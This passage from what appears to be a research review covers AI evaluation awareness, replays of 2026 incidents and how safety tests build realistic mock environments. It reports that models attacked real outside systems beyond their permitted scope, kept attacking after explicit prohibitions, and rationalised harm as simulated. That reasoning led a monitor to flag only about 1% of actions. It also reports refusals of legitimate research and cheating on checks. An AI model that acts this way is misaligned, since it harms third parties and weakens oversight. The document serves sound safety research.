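
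These prompts contained claims about evaluation and deployment, but not about whether the tools worked. Järviniemi and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of claims about the tools when they replayed a July 2026 incident and varied what models had read about whether their target was real. The next section describes this replay.

Steering a model's activations can change its suspicions without adding any text. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic did this for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. The company looked for internal features that had strengthened during alignment training and found several associated with fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed these, the model wrote much less often that it was in a test and misbehaved more.

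This result supports the worry that suspicion makes models look safer than they are. It also complicates the division between the two kinds of awareness. Suppressing features related to fakeness increased bad behaviour, although one might expect a model to behave worse when it thinks something is fake. Sonnet 4.5 may have mainly treated signs of fakeness as signs of a test.

Steering may change more than the model's suspicion, however. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) searched open-weight reasoning models for neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, whose activity changed when the model wrote that it was in a test. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary values cut stated evaluation awareness from 12.6–51.8% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most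 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, which they studied most closely, the model also refused fewer harmful requests as they held more neurons at those values.

It would be natural to conclude that QwQ-32B refused less because it no longer thought somebody was testing it. Feng and colleagues checked this by running the same 440 requests in three conditions. In condition A they left the model alone, and in B they held the neurons. In C they held the neurons but preserved the part of each layer's output that lay along a direction linked to refusal. If $\rho$ is the refusal rate in each condition, the total change is

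$$\rho_B - \rho_A = (\rho_C - \rho_A) + (\rho_B - \rho_C)$$

The last term is the part of the drop that comes from the neurons' direct effect on refusal. It made up about half of the total (48–57%, depending on how many neurons the researchers held). They divided the rest by whether the model had stated a suspicion in condition A. Responses with a stated suspicion accounted for only 4–10% of the drop, and the margin of error included zero. The remaining 39–47% came from responses without one. Unstated awareness could explain some of that, but so could other changes inside the model.

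A simpler comparison leads to the same conclusion. On questions where QwQ-32B didn't mention a test either with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 of the neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. These answers contained no written suspicion to remove, so something else must have caused the drop.

The experiment studied refusals by one fairly old model, so the shares may differ for an agent that works with tools. It does show that a model can lose its suspicion and some of its caution together, even if losing the suspicion didn't make it less cautious. The same could be true of Sonnet 4.5, since suppressing a feature for suspicious content may also weaken the model's ordinary wariness of suspicious requests.

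A model might detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to recognise directions added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of these additions with no false alarms. These models were trained to do this, so ordinary models may not notice. If one did, steering meant to remove its suspicion that it was being tested would give it a new reason to be suspicious.

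### Tests of skill and tests of conduct

A model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for as well as on whether it suspects one, though researchers often treat evaluation awareness as a single quantity. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sent Qwen3-32B each of 55 harmful requests from a safety benchmark 500 times, without giving it tools. They separated responses in which the model wrote that the user was testing its abilities, such as following instructions, from those in which it wrote that the user was testing its limits, such as whether it would refuse.

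| What the model thought the user was testing | Share of responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No stated suspicion | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Its limits | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some requests may make the model both refuse more often and think more about limits. But when Zhuang and Aranguri compared responses to the same request, the model still complied 32 percentage points more often if it thought the test was about its abilities.

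One experiment tested whether suspicion causes a change in compliance. It took responses that contained no suspicion, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a statement about a test, and let the model continue 50 times. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about testing the model's ability to follow complex instructions and one about testing its ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect, since sentences about testing abilities such as instruction-following reduce compliance according to the results section but reduce refusals according to the discussion. The table agrees with the discussion, but until the text is corrected, the experiment shows only that the type of suspicion affects compliance.

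AISI's hacking exercises are openly tests of ability, so a model that knows it is being tested may try harder. It has a reason to hold back only if it suspects that the test is of its conduct. Counting every mention of a test would therefore mix runs in which awareness encourages an attack with runs in which it prevents one.

Steering a model towards evaluation awareness can also change what it suspects is being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B this way, the share of its suspicions that concerned only its abilities rose from 28.9% to 57.0%, and the share that concerned only its limits fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. Measuring only how often the model mentioned a test would have missed this change, which matters because the model refused far more often with one suspicion than with the other.

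## When models took real systems for simulated ones

In AISI's hacking exercises, a model that called its surroundings simulated was right. In other tests in 2026, models made similar claims while attacking real companies and a real software developer. Investigators later replayed these incidents with edited evidence, which is a better way to learn why the models acted as they did than sorting runs by what the models wrote.

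### Three exercises with a live connection

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model entered an outside organisation's systems. Like AISI's exercises, these required the model to find hidden text on a target computer. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but didn't specify which systems the model could attack. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection live.

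The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and broke into the company's systems. This happened in four runs. In all four the model recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, hoping that the fictional company would install it. It first wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. Fifteen outside computers ran the software, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
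- An internal research model lost contact with its target, looked for another and broke into an unrelated company's system. It later recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than a failure of alignment. It considered the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable, given what the prompt had told them. It noted that only the newest model stopped, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

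Other companies have had similar incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues cite cases involving models from OpenAI and Meta. They also cite a September NBC News report in which Google said its model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

### Replaying the decisions

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that revised its July account. Its researchers restarted models from chosen points in the records, sometimes after editing what the model had just read, and used another model to write any further tool results.

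The research model's decision to stop was unusual. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about two times in three, but it could do a lot of damage before then. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent.

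What this model wrote about its environment did affect its actions. It stopped in every replay when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, in 14% when the opening was neutral, and in none when the opening called the environment a simulation. With an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

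For Opus 4.7, evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the attack was forbidden made a large one.

| What the researchers added | Replays with any action against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

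Almost all of the remaining actions after the notice only read information. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to enter the system. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. So Opus 4.7 correctly judged that the company was real rather than simulated, but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

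In a fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. After more failed attempts to quit, it attacked an outside system. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a wide range of tests and training and found no other incident as severe as these four.

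Mythos 5 was the least responsive to evidence. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet and not an imitation. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

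### A real person in AISI's test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at AISI in July. The prompt in Anthropic's tests had wrongly said there was no internet access, but AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 a connection. The model attempted an unsanctioned attack on an outside software project maintained by a real person who had no part in the test.

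iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". The model still treated the developers there as part of the test. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that AISI's early analysis found "a mixed picture" of how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. The Record reports AISI's view that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

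Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit harmful code. They produced a compaction summary of its work so far and corrected the wording, because the original summary called real people "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was real, for example that the account was much older than the exercise. Others stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised scope, that an attack would affect real people, and that it wouldn't help to find the hidden text. Models continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. An auditor model wrote the tool results, so the replay put nobody at risk.

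Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, just as it had with none. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo its earlier actions against the maintainer. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% would be worrying for such a plain instruction.

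Two details make the result with 16 clarifications somewhat less stark. "Continuing" included preparing an attack as well as attempting or completing one. The edited summary also still listed the attack among the model's next steps, so Mythos 5 was reading notes that ruled out a target but still included a plan to attack it. A summary without the old plan might have produced fewer attacks, though a sensible reader of the contradictory notes would have left the maintainer alone, or at least asked.

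The placement of a warning also matters. In Anthropic's replays, a user message limiting the task to the named systems made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read. The model stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own work followed the message, and 40% when three turns did. A clarification in the middle of a long summary is even worse placed, and it doesn't come from a user or developer.

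### What models said when asked

The AISI researchers also gave models the same summaries but asked them about the maintainer instead of letting them continue. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change along with its answers.

Two GPT models (5.5 and 5.6 Sol) and three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, possibly because it more often suspected an alignment test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation so often.

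The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most a slight one in the others. A question about harm may make a model more cautious by raising the possibility of harm.

The gap may exist because the models didn't think about the harm while attacking, rather than because they knew of it and went ahead anyway. The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, and only 11–57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have had all the information it needed to recognise the harm without ever considering it. Similarly, a bank's assistant might explain, when asked, that a transfer can't be reversed, but still make one without thinking about that.

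### Fifteen bad arguments

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, models that answered "simulated" often gave reasons that didn't support their conclusion. The researchers listed 15 types of reason they judged clearly invalid and had Opus 5 look for them in the answers. All the models they tested used some of these reasons, and Mythos 5 used the most. The shares in this selection appear to refer to Mythos 5's answers.

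| Supposed sign that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use such assistants |
| Computers in the exercise look up common online services | 86% | This has no particular connection to the maintainer |
| The exercise must be solvable | 34% | It assumes that the attack is the intended solution |
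| The project matches the theme of the exercise | 21% | Mythos 5 found the project by searching for that theme |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider | 17% | It assumes that somebody authorised the attack |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agree on the dates | 1% | Agreement is evidence against a simulation |

Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with most of these. For an observation $E$:

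$$\frac{P(\text{simulated} \mid E)}{P(\text{real} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{simulated})}{P(E \mid \text{real})} \times \frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{real})}$$

An observation favours a simulation only if the first ratio on the right is above 1, meaning it is more likely in a simulation than in reality. A real computer used in July 2026 will almost certainly show a date in 2026, so the date can't raise that ratio noticeably above 1. Agreement between independent sources gives a ratio below 1, because simulations are more likely to contain inconsistencies.

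The instructions for an AI assistant are more debatable. Järviniemi and colleagues think a human developer explains them equally well. But someone designing a target for an AI attacker might include them more often than an ordinary hobbyist would, which would make them weak evidence for a simulation. Even so, Mythos 5 treated such hints as close to proof.

The reasoning about dates resembles Gemini's disbelief that it was 2025, except that Gemini's mistake mostly wasted time.

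### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in *motivated reasoning*, meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it finish its assigned task acceptably. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own incident and calls the behaviour biased reasoning.

The AISI researchers argue that a lack of ability can't explain Mythos 5's invalid arguments, because it made more of them than less capable Claude models did. They also point out that every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which made the attack seem acceptable.

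The second argument is weaker than it looks, because honest mistakes would also have fallen mainly on the "simulated" side. The maintainer was real, so there were plenty of good arguments for that conclusion and mostly bad ones for the opposite. A better test would use a real target that the model may attack only if it is real, so that wrongly calling it simulated would make the task harder to finish. A model that makes honest mistakes should still call some of these targets simulated for bad reasons, but a model motivated to finish should do so less often.

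The change over time is stronger evidence. As Mythos 5 spent more turns on the attack in the AISI replay, it made more invalid arguments and said more often that the maintainer was simulated. The tool results gave it no good reason for this. Opus 5 judged those results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning, and found net evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, no net evidence in six, and evidence for a connection in one.

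Three other explanations could account for at least some of this behaviour.

Anthropic's prompt contained a false statement about internet access and set no limits on targets. This probably explains why its models initially believed they were in a simulation, and the effect of scope reminders suggests that a better prompt would have prevented some of the harm. AISI's prompt also told its model not to give up if its first approach failed. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because AISI's model had real internet access by design and continued after reading 16 corrections.

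A model that has spent much of its training in simulations could reasonably start out strongly expecting to be in one. If it is 99% sure, evidence that is ten times more likely in reality than in a simulation should only lower its confidence to about 91%. Such a model could see many signs of reality and still sincerely but wrongly conclude that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic tested how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence by showing each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, but the model's reasoning in the original run clearly did so for only 1%. This comparison overstates the bias because, unlike the original model, the fresh copies hadn't been told there was no internet access and were asked directly whether the evidence looked real.

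Other findings are harder to reconcile with an honest error. Just after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published the harmful software, it almost never acknowledged them. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that no operator would read (27% versus 13%), though Anthropic notes that this effect isn't large.

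Asking Mythos 5 why it was going ahead could make it more certain that its surroundings were simulated. In one case, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When questioned, it called that estimate a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence. Among cases where it had acknowledged some chance of harm, such questions led it to claim that its surroundings were certainly simulated in 56%. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

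Mythos 5 may have continued mainly because it had already been attacking, and its talk of a simulation may have been plausible-sounding text that accompanied the attack without causing it. This would explain why signs that the systems were real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did, and why a reminder lost its effect after a few turns of the model's own work. If so, "motivated reasoning" describes the text the model produced but doesn't explain the attack.

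The research model, at least, is a counterexample, since inserting sentences into its reasoning completely changed whether it stopped. For Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for the answer with a tool that translates the model's activations into written descriptions. The model called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of those the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can include made-up details, however, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

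There is fairly strong evidence that Mythos 5's chosen plan influenced what it wrote about reality, but much less evidence that it secretly knew the truth. Both investigations relied heavily on language models to classify the results. Both organisations were also partly investigating themselves, since Anthropic trained the model and AISI designed the test in which its incident happened. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI is sharing its records with METR for a separate review.

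### Where the habit may come from

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete a task, true or not. As mentioned earlier, training on invented tools may do this by rewarding models for treating made-up results as real.

Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it needed to buy a ticket and had only a colleague's payment card. It recognised that using the card could be financial misuse, then used it because this was "a sandbox anyway". The model was right that the website was fake, so it could learn to associate a true belief with careless behaviour. The same reasoning in a real shop would lead it to misuse somebody's card.

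In the group of computer tasks that Anthropic examined most closely, the rate of this habit fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, so the records don't show that training simply reinforced the habit. The rate at the end was still higher than in most other recent models.

A comparison of two training runs gives more direct evidence about prevention. Anthropic had prepared tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure, but it left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy. Its researchers later resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of alignment tasks. They had a model score biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 60 simulated runs. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more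 alignment tasks. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. The comparison relies on a model's grading and covers only 12 scenarios, but it suggests that training can teach a model to stop when a task has no acceptable solution.

### Simulation awareness in ordinary use

Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because users rarely ask a model to break into anything and released models have safeguards that were switched off for these tests. But in simulated tests, Anthropic also found related behaviour outside cybersecurity. In programming and data tasks that a model couldn't complete without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 never did.

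Models also sometimes suspect that real work is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a simulation awareness rate of 0.76% in internal deployment traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The figure comes from an addendum about GPT-6.1 Sol to the GPT-6 Astra system card. If the rate is a share of tasks, it is about one task in 130. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in one test of Astra, and a set of that size would contain about 410 cases at this rate.

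Some of these suspicions may be correct, because programmers often test their code against mock services. Many may be harmless, as when Gemini calls its search results simulated and then answers correctly. The rate doesn't show how often a suspicion changed what a model did.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation can be poor evidence that it is in one. Suppose that 100 of a company's 100,000 runs are simulated tests, and that its model says it is in a simulation in 24% of the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's exercises, and in 0.76% of the real runs. The model would then call 24 tests and about 759 real runs simulated, so the statement would be true only about 3% of the time. If half of the runs were tests, it would be true about 97% of the time. The two rates come from different tasks and may count different kinds of statement, so the example shows only how much the statement's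 reliability depends on the share of runs that are tests.

A model's false suspicion that its environment is simulated can also mislead another model that monitors it. When Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls, tool results and user messages.

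If the bank's assistant wrongly suspected that it was in a simulation, its reasoning might also persuade a monitor. But even a 5% chance that the money is real is a good reason for the assistant to ask before emptying an account.

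## How safety tests use mock tools, and what their results can show

A bank can't safely give an untested assistant real accounts to see whether it would empty them. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) faced a milder form of this problem in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, where they built a test around 281 tools from a company's production system. Live tools limit the number of requests, often have no separate copy for testing, and would let an agent's mistakes change real customers' data. The researchers therefore imitated the tools, as many safety tests do. This protects customers, but a test with fictional transfers shows how the assistant would handle real ones only if it would treat both alike.

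### Four ways to build a test bank

Testers have four main options. All but the first can keep track of changes, such as the €200 transfer in the earlier example.

| Design | What produces the tool result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies | A short function with prepared text | Can't record changes or handle actions that its author didn't foresee |
| Programmed environment | Code that reads and changes stored data | Somebody has to program every function |
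| LLM-simulated tools | Another language model | Contradictions and invented details |
| Isolated real system | The real software on a closed-off computer | Lacks outside services, or needs mocks of them |

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) used fixed tool replies for 110 harmful tasks, which also supplied the requests in the earlier comparison of chat and tools. One of its mock search functions looks for a single word in the query. If the word is there, the function returns the same two invented addresses every time. Otherwise, it reports no matches. Such functions have no effect outside the test and cost little to run. In September 2024, running a GPT-4o agent on all the public tasks cost about $1–4.

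Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that these tools make the tasks easier and less realistic, and treat a completed task as a proxy for harm. Fixed replies work well for measuring refusals, since it doesn't matter whether the results are believable if the model refuses at the outset. They are worse for measuring what a willing model could do, because a model that words its search differently from what the tool expects finds nothing and may get a lower harm score for that reason alone.

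*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in tool results. It uses four small programmed environments, including an office and a bank, whose tools read and change stored data. After each run, code compares the data before and after, so it can check whether money moved without relying on the agent's claims. The researchers avoided having a language model simulate the tools or judge the runs, because a planted instruction might mislead that model too.

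Programming mock tools takes work, and the simulated environment is still sparse. AgentDojo's bank has 11 tools and 16 user tasks, and an agent can only misbehave in ways that those tools allow. Some of its tasks also refer to dates in 2024, which a model running in 2026 could take as a clue that the environment is simulated.

Language models can write much of the code for mock tools. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), people wrote seven examples of each type of risk, and GPT-5.4 expanded them into a set of 1,072 scenarios and built tools that keep track of changes. In one scenario, an agent approved a building permit although the records it had looked up showed that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. On average, twelve agents acted unsafely in 47.1% of episodes. GPT-5.4 also played a user who pressed the agent to go ahead, so this figure isn't an estimate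 for ordinary use. GPT-5.4 was the main judge as well, although the average uses the verdicts of four judge models.

LLM-simulated tools need no programming. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2024) introduced ToolEmu, in which one language model writes the tool results and another judges the agent's safety. According to a workshop version of the paper, building tools and environments by hand is laborious, which makes rare but serious failures hard to find. Human reviewers considered 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found valid for the real world. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to ToolEmu's judge. Multiplying the two figures would give a valid failure rate of about 16% for that agent, but this assumes the same share of valid failures for every agent and ignores any failures that the judge missed.

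*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) used ToolEmu's 144 cases to compare how well agents identify risks in a record of actions with how safely they act themselves. It found a gap that persisted in more capable models.

The best-known current tool of this kind is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then invents the target model's instructions and tools, plays the user and writes the tool results. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

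Petri lets a researcher test a new idea in minutes, but its auditor has to invent the simulated environment as it goes along. Early versions gave tools vague names, such as `process_financial_data`, and didn't indicate how they might work. Anthropic changed the auditor's instructions to favour familiar tools like email and web search, but says the tools are still not fully realistic.

An isolated real system avoids most of this invention. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computer with real files and real error messages, as in the tests of failed tools by Kaynar and colleagues. But *Planarian* (2026) points out that an agent's surroundings also include outside services, while a sandbox confines only the tools that run locally. A bank's payment network, for example, would be outside the sandbox. The tester can disconnect it, which the agent may notice, or imitate it, which brings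 back the problems of mock tools. Leaving it connected risks a repeat of the July 2026 incidents.

### Details that give a mock away

A language model simulating a computer has to produce many details that a real computer would calculate, such as a file's hash. A hash is a string of characters computed from the file's content, and it almost certainly changes if the content changes. The model can easily write 64 characters that look like a hash, but it can't reliably compute the right ones. An unchanged file may therefore have different hashes in two tool results, or a file's hash may stay the same after the agent edits it.

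The model under test can't reliably compute hashes either, so it mostly has to look for contradictions. It may find some that aren't there, as GPT-6 Astra did when it miscounted the characters in a hash. A few hashes are easier to check, such as the hash of an empty file, which is always the same under a given method and appears on so many web pages that a model may remember it.

A harness can prevent many contradictions by running ordinary code for anything code can compute and storing earlier replies. Laskar and colleagues gave their simulator the conversation history and a cache so it could keep later results consistent with earlier ones.

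Other clues are harder to remove by programming. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) examined the reasons a judge model gave for recognising simulated programming sessions. These included surroundings that looked "too clean", unnatural users, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. When the researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and program code, the first three reasons became less common. Inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

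### Measuring realism

Testers could count how often the target model says it is in a test, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't state. They could also ask a model whether a finished transcript comes from a test. Kissane and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as tests.

They preferred a measure called the *realism win rate*. A judge model compares a transcript from a test with one from real use and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart, and 0% means it always picks the transcript from real use.

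Kissane and colleagues set programming tasks that included a check no honest solution could pass, and told the model not to alter the checks. Giving the auditor real material made the test look more real, raising the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often on these tasks. The researchers caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is in real use.

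The win rate depends heavily on the real transcripts chosen for comparison, and Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 in each set. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real material. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding real material raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary ones. A scenario may therefore have a low win rate only because its situation is unusual, even if the tool results are good.

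### Separating the task from the environment

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* measured these two causes separately. Its researchers used records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model summarised the task in each record, and Petri simulated a new session with the same task. Because the tasks matched, any difference between the real and simulated sessions had to come mainly from the environment. The researchers also simulated sessions in which the model worked for an AI company and had a chance to sabotage safety research, a task that did not appear in the real records.

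To make a test environment realistic, researchers intercepted Claude Code's requests to Anthropic's servers and copied its tools, instructions and context management. They then asked Claude models which of two sessions was more likely to be a test.

| Sessions compared | Main difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real work and the same tasks in AISI's simulation | Environment | The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance |
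| Sabotage scenarios in AISI's simulation and in the original Petri | Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 found AISI's version less test-like 74% of the time |
| Real work and sabotage scenarios in AISI's simulation | Mostly the task | All the models found the sabotage scenarios more test-like |

AISI's simulation was therefore almost realistic enough to pass for real work when the task was ordinary. But better tool results can't make a sabotage scenario look ordinary, and the models often mentioned the high stakes when they identified these scenarios as tests.

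The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of its four models. A judge model flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. Two of the models often refused to help with the research. Such refusals also happened outside the test, when Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI's researchers with their actual work.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid unusual tasks by reusing real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers removed identifying details from users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. Other models counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the responses. After the new model's release, the researchers made the same counts in real use and compared them with their predictions.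 They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

They also compared signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. One measure was *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model's work.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons explicitly that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% |
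| A separate detector classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |

On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. For explicit reasoning about an alignment test, this puts the replayed rate between 0.007% and 0.047%. In traditional alignment tests, the rate of such reasoning was about 67 to 1,489 times the rate in real use, and the rate of metagaming was about 516 to 634 times as high.

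This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from poor imitation. The replayed conversations contained ordinary requests while the alignment tests contained temptations and dilemmas, so the task changed along with the environment. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations it had begun itself, which are easier to make realistic than conversations begun by another model.

The replays gave useful but uneven forecasts. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the cases where they could be compared with OpenAI's older tests, which were right in 54% of those cases. The replays' predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming the rates would be the same as the previous model's.

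The largest prediction error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay environment and the real one.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. To address this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write the tool results, and tested the method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. GPT-5.4 had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. It could also run suitable commands on the copied code and return the real output.

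A judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without this help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is almost exactly chance. But the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had improved the simulator against it over eight rounds, so another model might find clues that this one missed.

Replays work well for common misbehaviour but not for rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. A replay also cannot show what a model would do with an opportunity that never came up in the old conversations, so testers still have to invent scenarios to find that out.

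### Spending more on each simulated action

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter for invented scenarios. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before it reaches the target model, and sends it back for rewriting if it is too implausible. The filter reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being evaluated by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the seed instructions reduced it by 21.7%, and doing both reduced it by 47.3%.

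As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among more ordinary material. A tester who looked only at the scores might have concluded that these models had become more restrained.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that need more resources. In the first, *critique refinement*, a copy of the target model criticises a draft of the auditor's next action, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the more realistic version. The main experiment put four drafts through two rounds of this process and then compared the winners. The second, DISH, runs the target inside a real agent program, such as Claude Code, and intercepts communication between the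 two. The table gives realism win rates, and those for DISH come from a separate set of programming scenarios.

| Target model | Petri | Critique refinement | Petri, programming | DISH, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

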